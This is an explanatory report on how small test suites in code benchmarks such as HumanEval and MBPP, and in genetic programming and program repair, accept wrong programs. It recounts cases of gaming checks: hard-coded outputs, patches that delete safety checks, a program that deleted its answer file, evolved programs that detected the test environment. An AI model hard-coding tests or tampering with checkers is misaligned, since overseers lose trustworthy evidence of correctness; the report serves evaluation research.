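# Insufficient Test Suites in Code-Generation Benchmarks for Language Models

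## How tests decide whether generated code is correct

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks for measuring how well a language model writes programs. Each task has a description of what the program should do and a test suite, which is a set of inputs with their expected results. The model writes a program, a script runs it on the test inputs, and the benchmark counts the program as correct if every result matches the expected one.

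Passing the tests shows only that a program is correct on the inputs tested. Even a small function usually accepts more inputs than anyone could test, and the two best-known benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, typically test between three and ten per task. Some programs therefore pass even though they are wrong on untested inputs.

Running generated code to check it was an improvement on the earlier practice of scoring its textual similarity to a reference solution, with measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval and OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs for the same task and found that they overlapped considerably. Two programs can do the same thing with very different code, and one wrong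 character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference solution.

### From task description to verdict

In the first HumanEval task, the model receives the opening of a Python function called has_close_elements, including its docstring, a comment describing what the function is for. The function should check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. One example in the docstring gives the answer False for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and the threshold 0.5. The model continues the text by writing the body of the function. Sampling stops when the model starts an unindented line, such as a new function or a print statement.

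OpenAI's grading script builds a single program by joining the prompt, the model's continuation, the task's tests, and a last line that runs the tests on the finished function. Each test is an assertion, a line that raises an error unless the function returns the expected value. If the whole program runs without an error, the script records "passed". Otherwise it records "timed out" or "failed", so one failed assertion is enough to fail the program. HumanEval allows three seconds by default for all of a task's tests, according to Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* Because nobody has read the code before it runs, Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox that protected the host machine and the network.

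Researchers call the source of a test's expected result the *oracle*. In most HumanEval tests, the oracle is a value that a person wrote into the assertion. In a few tasks, the test computes the expected result by running the *reference solution*, the benchmark's own program for the task.

This procedure can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong program that the tests accept. For example, HumanEval's task 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports a program that passed even though it turned decimal numbers into whole ones, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. A *false negative* is a correct program that the tests reject. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MBPP, describes likely sources of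 false negatives in that benchmark, such as tests that compared decimal numbers for exact equality or required one order for results whose order did not matter. A proof checker would verify a program for every input, but unit tests take what *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, calls a "black-box approach" and check only the program's output.

A program that passes every test is *plausible*, whether or not it is correct. To find out which plausible programs are correct, researchers use *held-out tests*, which were not available while the programs were being written or selected. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs for each problem in APPS, a collection of competition problems. They kept the programs that passed the three examples in the problem statement and graded those on the problem's held-out unit tests. On the introductory problems, a single program from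 the filtered set passed the unit tests 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% without the filter.

*Hard-coding*, or special-casing, is a kind of false positive in which the program contains the expected outputs of particular tests and does not solve the task. One MBPP task is to write a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, 895 and so on. Its three tests use 383, which is a Woodall number, and 254 and 200, which are not. Austin and colleagues' model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else.

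### What HumanEval and MBPP contain

HumanEval has 164 tasks, each with a function signature, a docstring, a reference solution and tests. People wrote all the tasks by hand because Codex was trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which might have included any existing problem and its solution.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 tasks. For each task, a crowdworker with basic knowledge of Python wrote a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three test cases that the function had to pass. Half the reference solutions are five lines or shorter. Austin and colleagues set aside 500 tasks for testing and used the rest for prompts, fine-tuning and validation. They also inspected part of the collection, found vague statements and odd function signatures, and produced an edited set of 426 tasks. Later papers often use a subset of about that size. For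 example, *ConAIR* (2024), which proposes a code-generation method, lists 427 tasks with an average of 3.1 tests each.

Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per HumanEval task and *ConAIR* reports 7.77, while Liu and colleagues report 9.6. Most of the difference comes from four tasks, such as adding two numbers, whose tests compare the program with the reference solution on over 100 random inputs. Liu and colleagues count each comparison as a test, and their average drops to 7.3 without these tasks. The remaining gap between 7.3 and 7.7 presumably reflects another difference in counting. The median is 7, and at least one task has a single test.

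The benchmarks also differ in what the model sees. MBPP's standard prompt gives the problem statement, adds "Your code should satisfy these tests", and lists the three assertions that will grade the program. HumanEval keeps its test suite out of the prompt, so the model sees only the examples in the docstring, which vary in number and format from task to task. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translates both benchmarks into other programming languages, argues that hidden tests are "a significantly better way to evaluate code generation" and removes the assertions from MBPP's prompts. It also adds a function signature to every prompt, because the assertions had supplied the function's name and number of arguments.

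In 2021, showing a model some of the tests seemed to do little harm. When Austin and colleagues showed their model one assertion instead of three, it solved only three fewer problems, and they concluded that it was mostly not using the tests to work out what the program should do. The model had been trained to continue web text and had never been rewarded for passing tests.

### The pass@k score

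A language model samples its output at random, so the same prompt yields different programs, and the score depends on how many tries the model gets. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k programs sampled for a task passes all its tests, averaged over the tasks. Drawing exactly k programs and checking whether any of them passes gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues draw more programs than they need and compute for each task

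pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of programs sampled for the task (200 in their experiments), c is the number that passed every test, and k is the number of tries scored, up to 100. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k different programs drawn at random from the n all failed. If fewer than k programs failed, the fraction is zero and the task scores 1.

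If n = 10 programs are sampled, c = 2 of them pass and k = 5, then 56 of the 252 ways to choose five programs miss both that passed, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Computing 1 − 0.8⁵ from the observed pass rate of 0.2 gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler calculation is too low on average, whereas their estimator is unbiased. Theirs is unbiased because any particular k samples all fail with probability (1−q)^k, where q is the model's true pass rate on the task, and the fraction averages over every possible choice of k samples.

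Scores rise steeply with k. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100. Austin and colleagues' main MBPP result similarly counts a task as solved if at least one of 80 samples passes. Their largest model solved about 60% of tasks this way, while only about one sample in six passed. Chen and colleagues define c as the number of correct samples, but the script counts all programs that pass the tests, so c includes every false positive.

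### How much a few tests can catch

If a program gives the wrong answer on a fraction p of all valid inputs, it passes a test on one randomly drawn input with probability 1−p, and passes tests on t independently drawn random inputs with probability (1−p)^t.

| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Survives 3 tests | Survives 10 tests | Survives 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | almost never |
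| 20% | 51% | 11% | almost never |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

MBPP uses three tests per problem, which catch programs that are wrong on about half of inputs or more but miss most programs that fail on only a small part of the input range. Reducing the chance that a faulty program passes every test to below 5% takes 59 tests if the program is wrong on 5% of inputs, and 299 if it is wrong on 1%.

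### Choosing among many candidates

Tests are also used to pick one program from many candidates, and the proportion of right to wrong candidates then matters as much as the quality of the tests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates for a hard task, of which 10 are right, and the tests accept all 10 and reject 98% of the 990 wrong ones. About 30 programs pass, and about 20 of those are wrong.

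Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a share r of the samples is right, and the tests accept a share h of the right programs and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of right programs among those accepted is hr / (hr + f(1−r)). The number of samples does not appear in it. More sampling makes it likelier that something passes, but a program picked at random from those that pass is right at most that often, which in the example is 34% of the time. The same numbers give the following picture as the samples increase:

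| Programs sampled | At least one passes the tests | At least one is right | A program picked from those that pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 34% |

pass@k reports the second column. At k = 100 the benchmark would score this task at 95%, while someone who had to use one of the programs would get a right one in 32% of cases. For a task that the model cannot solve at all, the score is pure error: with no right programs and 2% of the wrong ones accepted, the chance that at least one of 100 samples passes is still 87%. Liu and colleagues saw the effect of k when they enlarged HumanEval's test suite, which lowered scores by up to 19.3% at k = 1 and by up to 28.9% at k = 100.

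Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives also became more common as the number of attempts grew. This surprised them at first because each sample is independent, but the mix of tasks explains it. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be wrong. They could not explain why the rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gentle for the Code Llama models. When they counted a benefit of 1 for each correct program and a penalty of 4 for each false positive, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with computation treated as free.

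The 2% in the example is at the low end of what Iyengar measured. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the Vicuna-7B programs that HumanEval+, an enlarged test suite, showed to be wrong. For GPT-4o, a much stronger model, they accepted 31%. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, but they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, so the two findings can both be true. If a model is right nine times in ten and the tests accept 31% of its errors, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a model is right one time in ten and the tests accept 1.5% of its errors, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

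### Tests that resemble one another

The survival formula assumes that each test is an independent random draw from all valid inputs. In practice, one person usually writes the tests with a few typical cases in mind, and the second and third often repeat the first with different values. MBPP's task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. None of the three test strings contains the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues found that all the solutions their model produced deleted every occurrence of the character, and all of them passed. If half of all valid inputs contained the character three or more times, three independent random tests would miss this fault one time in eight. The three actual tests always miss it, and adding more tests in which the character appears at most twice would not help.

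A program may fail only on an empty list. If there is an even chance that the test author will think of that case, the program will pass at least half the time, whether the author writes three tests or a hundred.

Some wrong programs also fail on many more inputs than others, which slows the gain from extra tests even when the tests are independent. Suppose half the wrong programs fail on 50% of inputs and the other half on 1%. After ten tests, 45% of the wrong programs survive, nearly all of them from the group with the rare fault. Putting the average failure rate of about 25% into the formula would give only 5%.

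A well-chosen test can be much more likely to expose a fault than the formula predicts. There are seven Woodall numbers from 1 to 1,000, so the hard-coded program that recognises only 383 is wrong on the other six. A hundred tests with random numbers from that range would miss the fault more than half the time, while a single test with the number 7 exposes it.

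## What genetic programming and program repair had found before 2021

Two older fields had already built systems that search for programs by running candidates against tests. Genetic programming, set out in John Koza's 1992 book of that name, evolves programs from scratch. Automated program repair starts from a faulty program and searches for a change that makes it pass its test suite. Research on repair grew quickly, from 15 papers in 2009 to 30 in 2012, according to Weimer's (2013) conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*.

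### Evolving programs against fitness cases

A genetic programming system begins with a population of programs, usually random. It runs each program on a set of *fitness cases*, which are inputs paired with correct outputs, and scores it by the number of cases it gets right or by the size of its errors. It then copies the better-scoring programs more often and varies the copies, either by changing code at random (mutation) or by exchanging pieces between two programs (crossover). The copies form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a program has a perfect score or the computing budget runs out. In *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, Helmuth and Spector (2015) recommend setting that budget as a maximum number of program evaluations per run, which is roughly equivalent to k in pass@k.

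Suppose the task is to evolve a function that returns x² + x, and the fitness cases give the answers 0, 2, 6 and 12 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. A program with four branches, each returning one stored answer, gets a perfect score. So does a program that computes x² + x + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3), because the last term is zero for all four inputs. Both score as well as a correct program, but for the input 4, where the right answer is 20, the first returns nothing and the second returns 44.

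A program that stores answers can also be easier to evolve in small steps than one that computes them. If the score is the number of cases passed, a program with one correct branch scores 1, a second branch raises the score to 2, and selection favours each addition. The program x² is close to the right formula, but it passes only the case 0, as does a program that always returns 0. More fitness cases help because storing 200 answers takes 200 branches, so a limit on program length favours the formula.

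Evolved programs with perfect scores often failed on unseen data, so researchers split the examples into training cases for the search and held-out cases for judging the result. On benchmark tasks from the mid-2010s, many runs produced programs that passed every training case but failed on the held-out ones. Smaller evolved programs seem to generalize better, and deleting code that makes no difference on the training cases can help.

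A program can also score perfectly without storing any answers if the test cases share an accidental regularity. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who work with artificial evolution, describes an experiment in which small neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters changed the edible objects in every generation so that evolution could not build in the answers, but they always alternated food and poison. The best networks ignored the objects and reversed their response after each one, and they scored well until the experimenters randomized the order. The test strings in MBPP's task 11 have a similar regularity, since none contains the character more than twice.

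### How GenProg searches for a patch

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), applied the method to bugs in existing C programs. Their system, GenProg, needs no formal specification of what the program should do. It needs the source code and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. The search runs as follows:

1. GenProg compiles the program and checks that it fails the tests for the bug and passes all the others. Weimer says that this check caught a large share of the early problems in reproducing results.
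2. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the bug, using the statements that the failing test executes.
3. It creates variants of the program by deleting, copying or reordering statements. It never writes a new expression, so any statement that it inserts comes from elsewhere in the same program.
4. It compiles each variant and runs the tests. The more tests a variant passes, the higher its fitness.
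5. It keeps the variants with high fitness, varies them again, and stops when one passes every test.

*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on GenProg, points out that random editing can work because most bugs are small, a change of one or two lines is often enough, and the code needed for a repair often exists somewhere in the program already. It also reports that about 30% of random changes to source code do no harm. This tolerance lets the search make several changes without breaking the program, but it also complicates testing. When testers make mutants, which are deliberately altered copies of a program, a mutant may still pass the tests either because the change makes no difference or because a test is missing.

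The fitness score gave the search little guidance. For most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark, only one test failed at the start. If the suite has 100 tests, the unrepaired program scores 99 and any plausible patch scores 100, so there is no intermediate score for selection to favour. RSRepair, a later system that makes the same kinds of change but picks them at random, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg. In this setting the search amounts to drawing candidates until one passes, so the selection arithmetic for sampled programs applies directly.

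One of GenProg's first repairs was to nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. Five tests checked the server's ordinary functions, such as fetching a page, but none required a POST request to work. According to Weimer, GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST function, the kind of fault that later critics found. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

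### Qi and colleagues re-examine the patches

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at about $8 each. RSRepair reportedly fixed all 24 of the bugs its developers tried, and AE, which searches in a fixed order instead of at random, reportedly fixed 54 of the 105. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded these systems' patches and checked them in two stages.

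They first ran the patched programs on the same test inputs the systems had used and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Most of the patches failed, including 304 of GenProg's 414. The systems had accepted them because many test scripts did not check the output. In libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal that it ran without an error. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted, 137 gave wrong output on a test input.

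The failure for PHP, a programming language, was more intricate. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran that script with the patched version of the language. A bad patch could therefore break the script that was supposed to detect it. GenProg then read the script's exit status, a number in which Unix systems keep the exit code in the upper eight bits and a record of any crash in the lower eight. The harness, the program that runs the tests and collects the results, threw away the lower eight bits and accepted the patch if the rest was zero. When a patch made the script crash with a segmentation fault, which is an illegal memory access, the upper bits were zero and the harness recorded a pass. Only 29 of the 167 accepted PHP patches really passed all the tests. (The paper also gives the total as 196, but only 167 fits its other figures.)

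Qi and colleagues then judged whether each plausible patch was correct by studying it in context and comparing it with the developers' fix. For every wrong patch, they had a test input that exposed the error.

| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only remove functionality | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
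| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | – | – | all | 27 | 3 |

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 were wrong. These counts give extra weight to bugs for which GenProg found many similar patches, but the result is similar when counted by bug, since 16 of the 18 bugs with a plausible patch had no correct one. For RSRepair, Qi and colleagues examined only the first five patches per bug. They also found that 36 of the benchmark's 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to the program's behavior, so the systems had to rediscover a developer's decision from the tests alone.

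Almost all the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting a statement or block, or making a function return or the program exit early. The patches could look complicated, so this was often hard to see. They usually passed because only the test for the bug used the affected feature. If that test fails because a safety check triggers when it should not, deleting the check makes the test pass without causing any other test to fail.

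Some of these deletions were dangerous. One bug in libtiff was a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for its storage. The generated patches removed the check, which reintroduced a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Other patches removed ordinary features, such as the compression program gzip's ability to decompress non-empty files.

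Qi and colleagues built Kali, in the last row of the table, to test how much of the earlier success came from deletion. It can only force a condition to be always true or always false, insert an early return, or remove a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the bug, until one passes all the tests. That gave it fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, while the earlier systems seem to have searched tens of thousands. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other systems. In two of the three correct cases, the developers had also fixed the bug by deleting an if statement.

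Kali works as a control experiment because it cannot add code. If it does as well as GenProg on a set of tests, passing those tests is poor evidence that GenProg can repair programs. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali as a repair tool, but they found its patches useful for locating bugs, since a deletion that makes the failing test pass is often in the line or function that the developers later changed.

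### Why better tests did not produce better patches

Qi and colleagues next asked whether GenProg would find correct patches if the tests were stronger. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the known wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced a wrong patch. The new runs produced 13 patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they wrote two more tests to exclude these patches, GenProg found none.

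The likely reason is that GenProg had hardly any correct patches to find. SPR, a system with a richer set of possible changes, could in principle express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg could express only three of those patches. In the formula for choosing among candidates, this is the case where the share of right programs is zero. Stronger tests then reduce the number of wrong programs accepted but cannot produce a right one.

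Two years earlier, Weimer had put the relation in a formula, which says that repair quality is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite. For the web server nullhttpd, the technique could find a good repair and the tests were the limit, so adding one test was enough. In most of the re-runs, the technique was the limit. Prophet, which ranks candidate patches by their resemblance to patches written by people, found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs by adding a source of information besides the tests.

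Le Goues and colleagues, who developed GenProg, accept that tests are only a partial specification, but argue that comparison with the fix written by a program's own developers is probably too strict a standard. One of GenProg's patches for OpenLDAP, a directory server, removed a faulty loop and so limited one kind of numeric tag to values up to 127. The official fix had no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

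They also describe a trial in which GenProg closed a security hole in a web server's copy of PHP and in doing so disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If nobody is available to fix a serious hole, a deletion like this may be an acceptable stopgap.

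These cases show that deleting code can be harmless, but they do little to support the 2012 results. Replaying past traffic covers the inputs that users commonly send, while a missing safety check does damage on inputs that an attacker picks. Qi and colleagues also had a failing input for every patch they called wrong, so their verdicts did not depend on differences in the code's text. In 2025, ISSTA, the software-testing conference where their analysis appeared, honoured it as the conference's most influential paper.

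### Grading patches with a second test suite

Earlier evaluations had generally used the same tests to find a patch and to judge whether it was correct. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues took patches that GenProg and RSRepair had found with one test suite and graded them with an independent suite. A patch that passed the first suite but failed some tests in the second had overfit to the tests used in the search.

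Smith and colleagues found that when a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. If a program passes 95 of 100 held-out tests, a patch can fix at most five and can break any of the other 95. A patch that deletes a shared function to satisfy one failing test can easily break more tests than it fixes.

The study also compared the tools with novice programmers fixing the same kind of program. The novices overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. Beginners are a low standard for a repair tool, but the result shows that overfitting is not limited to random search.

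Grading with a second suite is faster than judging every patch by hand, and it measures how much of the program still works, not just whether the patch is right. But a patch that passes both suites is still only plausible. The 13 wrong patches from the GenProg re-runs had passed a suite that Qi and colleagues strengthened to reject wrong patches.

Some repair tools construct a patch instead of searching for one by trial and error. They use symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values, to work out what a piece of code must compute for the tests to pass, and then build an expression that computes it. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found that these tools also overfit, in various ways. The construction guarantees the right result only on the inputs in the test suite.

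### Anecdotes about tests and checkers

Lehman and colleagues collected several stories about GenProg, most of which also appear in the slides of Weimer's 2013 talk. The two accounts agree in substance but are not independent, because Weimer is one of the collection's many authors. However, he worked on GenProg, and his slides are five years older than the collection.

In the best-known story, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes sorted incorrectly. Their tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time ("the empty set" in the slides), which passed because it had no adjacent numbers to compare. A list of zeros would also pass, even if the tests required the right length. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Weimer notes that more tests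 led to a better repair.

In another story from experiments with evolved programs, the fitness score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the file of correct answers when it ran, and the scoring procedure gave full marks if the file was missing. According to Lehman and colleagues, the deletion gave every program in the population a perfect score.

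In a third case, to stop infinite loops, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. These used no processor time while sleeping, so they never reached the limit.

Weimer's slides also list the PHP crashes that counted as passes. Qi and colleagues provided independent evidence for this example when they found the responsible lines in GenProg's harness and counted the patches it had wrongly accepted.

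The empty list and the deleted file are different kinds of failure. The sorting program passed an intact test that checked too little. The program that deleted the answers changed the test itself, and more inputs would not have helped while the file was missing. Preventing that kind of failure requires putting the answers and the scoring procedure where the program cannot reach them. Other GenProg variants closed the command shell that had started them, filled the memory until Linux shut GenProg down, or sent developers so many emails that Amazon's cloud service warned the researchers about spam. None of this helped a program pass, but it shows how much random edits could affect outside the program without a sandbox. Even a sandbox like the one used for Codex does not by itself separate a program from its tests, and HumanEval's grading script runs the two together.

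Even a checker that programs cannot tamper with can still fail if its inputs never change. Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, wanted to study small self-copying programs without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

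Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking the copying rates of lines of descent in the main population, so there was no separate test for programs to detect.

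Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises happen. But they say the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for. They add that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs in the GenProg cases.

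From this experience Weimer drew three questions to ask of any test, which were whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass it. An empty program would pass a test that only requires the program to finish within ten seconds, or one that only checks that a certain error message is absent from the output. He also found tests in large open-source projects that would reject correct programs. One passed only before December 31, 2012. Another generated a random identifier beginning with 999 but, because of a typo, checked that it began with 9996.

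### Generated tests and the missing oracle

If a repair overfits because there are too few tests, one remedy is to generate more automatically. Existing tools could already generate inputs. EvoSuite, for example, searches for inputs that exercise as much of a Java program's code as possible. Determining the correct output for each new input is harder. EvoSuite runs the program and records whatever it returns as the expected result. This works when developers trust the current program and want to know if a later change breaks it. In repair, the only program available is the faulty one, so the recorded results may be wrong.

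Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, illustrate the problem with an addition function that subtracts by mistake when its first argument is 10. A test generator produces the correct test add(5, 5) = 10 for this function, but it also produces add(10, 8) = 2, which passes only if the bug remains.

Suppose the suite written by people contains one test of the bug, add(10, 1) = 11. Three possible patches then fare as follows:

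| Patched function returns | add(10, 1) = 11 (written by a person) | add(5, 5) = 10 (generated) | add(10, 8) = 2 (generated) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y in all cases | pass | pass | fail | yes |
| x − y if x is 10 and y is not 1, otherwise x + y | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 11 in all cases | pass | fail | fail | no |

If a patch must pass every test, the generated tests reject the correct patch and accept the one that treats the tested input as a special case.

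Yu and colleagues therefore designed two less strict ways of using generated tests. MinImpact is for systems like GenProg that can produce many plausible patches. It runs the generated tests on each patched program and chooses the patch that fails the fewest, on the assumption that a good patch changes the program's behaviour as little as possible. In the example, the patches fail one, none and two of the generated tests. MinImpact would reject the function that always returns 11 but choose the special case over the correct patch.

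Their other method, UnsatGuided, is for tools that turn tests into logical constraints and use a solver to find code that satisfies them. It drops a generated test if the test's constraint contradicts those from the human-written tests. If a human-written test is add(10, 1) = 11, UnsatGuided would drop the generated test add(10, 1) = 9. It would keep the wrong test add(10, 8) = 2 as long as the solver can write a condition on y, because the code could then satisfy both tests.

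Yu and colleagues tried both methods on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. In an earlier experiment on Defects4J by Martinez and colleagues, three repair tools had found plausible patches for 47 bugs, but correct patches for only nine of them. In Yu and colleagues' study, the generated tests often changed which patch the tools produced, but seldom turned a wrong patch into a correct one.

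Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) explain why in a revised version of the work, *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*. They distinguish patches that break something that worked before from patches that fix the bug on only some of the affected inputs. UnsatGuided reduced new breakage for 16 of 19 bugs but had very little effect on incomplete fixes. Generated tests use the old program's recorded behaviour as their oracle, so they can catch new breakage where that program was right, but the recorded answer is wrong wherever the program was wrong. UnsatGuided did not spoil any patch that was already correct, and it led to some additional correct patches.

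Other researchers looked for a different oracle. As Yu and colleagues describe, Xin and Reiss generated inputs on which the patched and unpatched programs behave differently and asked a person for the right answer. Yang and colleagues checked two rules that apply to any program, that it should not crash and should not misuse memory. Asking a person works for any input but is slow. The rules can be checked automatically, but they miss every wrong answer from a program that follows them, such as the empty list returned by the sorting program.

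Weimer had proposed generating inputs together with partial oracles as a compromise in 2013. A tool would monitor a running program, collect properties that always seem to hold, and keep those that detect mutant programs. He warned that this relies on common behaviour being correct, which it may not be.

Expected results for new tests are easier to obtain for HumanEval and MBPP than in program repair, because the benchmarks' reference solutions can supply them for any new input. These results are as reliable as the reference solutions.

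### What the earlier record led one to expect

The following list is this report's own summary of both fields' findings, written as expectations that evidence from language models can confirm or refute. Where an author had already stated a point, the list names that author.

1. *A small test suite will accept some wrong programs.* Le Goues and colleagues state the principle: it is always possible to construct a program that satisfies a partial specification and does not generalize. If it holds for a benchmark, adding valid tests will make some of the passing programs fail.

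2. *Among the programs that pass, wrong ones can outnumber right ones.* They did so by 105 to 5 among GenProg's plausible patches. This should happen where right candidates are rare, so on hard tasks with many samples and not on easy ones.

3. *Trivial or destructive programs will often pass.* Qi and colleagues showed this for deletions, and Weimer's three questions assume it. A model that writes a new function has nothing to delete, so destructive solutions should appear mainly when models edit existing software, as they do in the repair-style benchmarks that came later.

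4. *Held-out tests will expose many wrong programs but not all of them.* Each round of added tests should catch fewer new errors, and a program that survives is still only plausible.

5. *Generated tests will help only as far as their oracle allows.* Yu and colleagues reached this conclusion for repair. Benchmarks with a good reference solution should gain more from generated tests than repair did, and an error in a reference solution should turn into wrong tests.

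6. *A search that can reach the checking procedure may exploit it.* In both the deleted answer file and the PHP crashes, a program's effect on the checker raised its score. Developers did not reward the models of 2021 for passing tests, so the expectation applies to them only weakly. It should matter more once developers train or select models by their test results and let the generated code run where it can affect the tests.

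## The first measurements on language models, 2021–2022

Austin and colleagues published MBPP in August 2021, a month after HumanEval, and included a rough estimate of how often its tests accepted wrong programs. In February 2022, DeepMind researchers checked accepted programs from three benchmarks by hand and found much higher error rates. They also generated new tests for one of the benchmarks, which removed most of the wrong programs but left many that were too slow.

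### Adversarial tests for MBPP

Task 11 in MBPP is to remove the first and last occurrence of a character, but its original tests accepted programs that deleted every occurrence. The first three rows of the table show those tests, and the last two show tests that Austin and colleagues wrote later.

| String | Character | Right answer | Answer if the program deletes every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
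| hello | l | heo | heo |
| abcda | a | bcd | bcd |
| PHP | P | H | H |
| hellolloll | l | helollol | heoo |
| (empty) | l | (empty) | (empty) |

The fourth row exposes the mistake. All the model's samples made it, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed it.

The mistake fits a pattern that Austin and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper, in which the model solves a more common version of the problem it was given. For example, when asked for the largest number that a list of digits can form, it returned the largest digit. MBPP's tests usually caught this kind of error, but they missed it in task 11 because the common problem and the actual one happen to have the same answers on all three tests.

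To see how common such cases were, the team wrote adversarial tests for 50 of the 500 test tasks, using inputs meant to break programs that had passed. The model had at least one passing program for 33 of the 50 tasks under the original tests, and for 29 with the new tests added. The team concluded that about 12% of the solutions they had counted (4 of 33) would fail adversarial tests, and that almost 90% would generalize.

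The 12% is a share of tasks, although the paper applies it to solutions. A task stayed among the 29 if any of its 80 sampled programs passed the new tests, even if every other program that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The share of passing programs that were wrong could therefore have been higher than 12%. It could also have been lower, since many solved tasks had only one or two passing programs, and the four lost tasks may have been among them.

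The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 28%, because it rests on four cases out of 33. Any fault that the test writers did not think of would make the true figure higher than the estimate.

False negatives, where tests reject correct programs, may have affected the score more than false positives. Austin and colleagues compared 100 problems before and after they edited the collection by hand. The editing changed the text of 56 of these problems and the tests of 30. The largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited versions, a gain of 16 percentage points. The adversarial tests had lowered the solve rate by 8 points on the sample they were applied to. Much of the gain from editing probably came from clearer problem statements, so it does not measure false negatives alone.

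### Evidence on hard-coding

The task behind the hard-coded Woodall program states only that the function should check whether a number "is woodall or not". Neither the statement nor the tests explain that such a number has the form n × 2ⁿ − 1. The model wrote:

```python
def is_woodall(n):
    result = False
    if n == 383:
        result = True
    return result
```

(The paper prints the fourth line as "return = True", which is invalid Python and could not have passed, so the line presumably read as shown here.) A function that always returns the same value would fail, because the tests expect True once and False twice.

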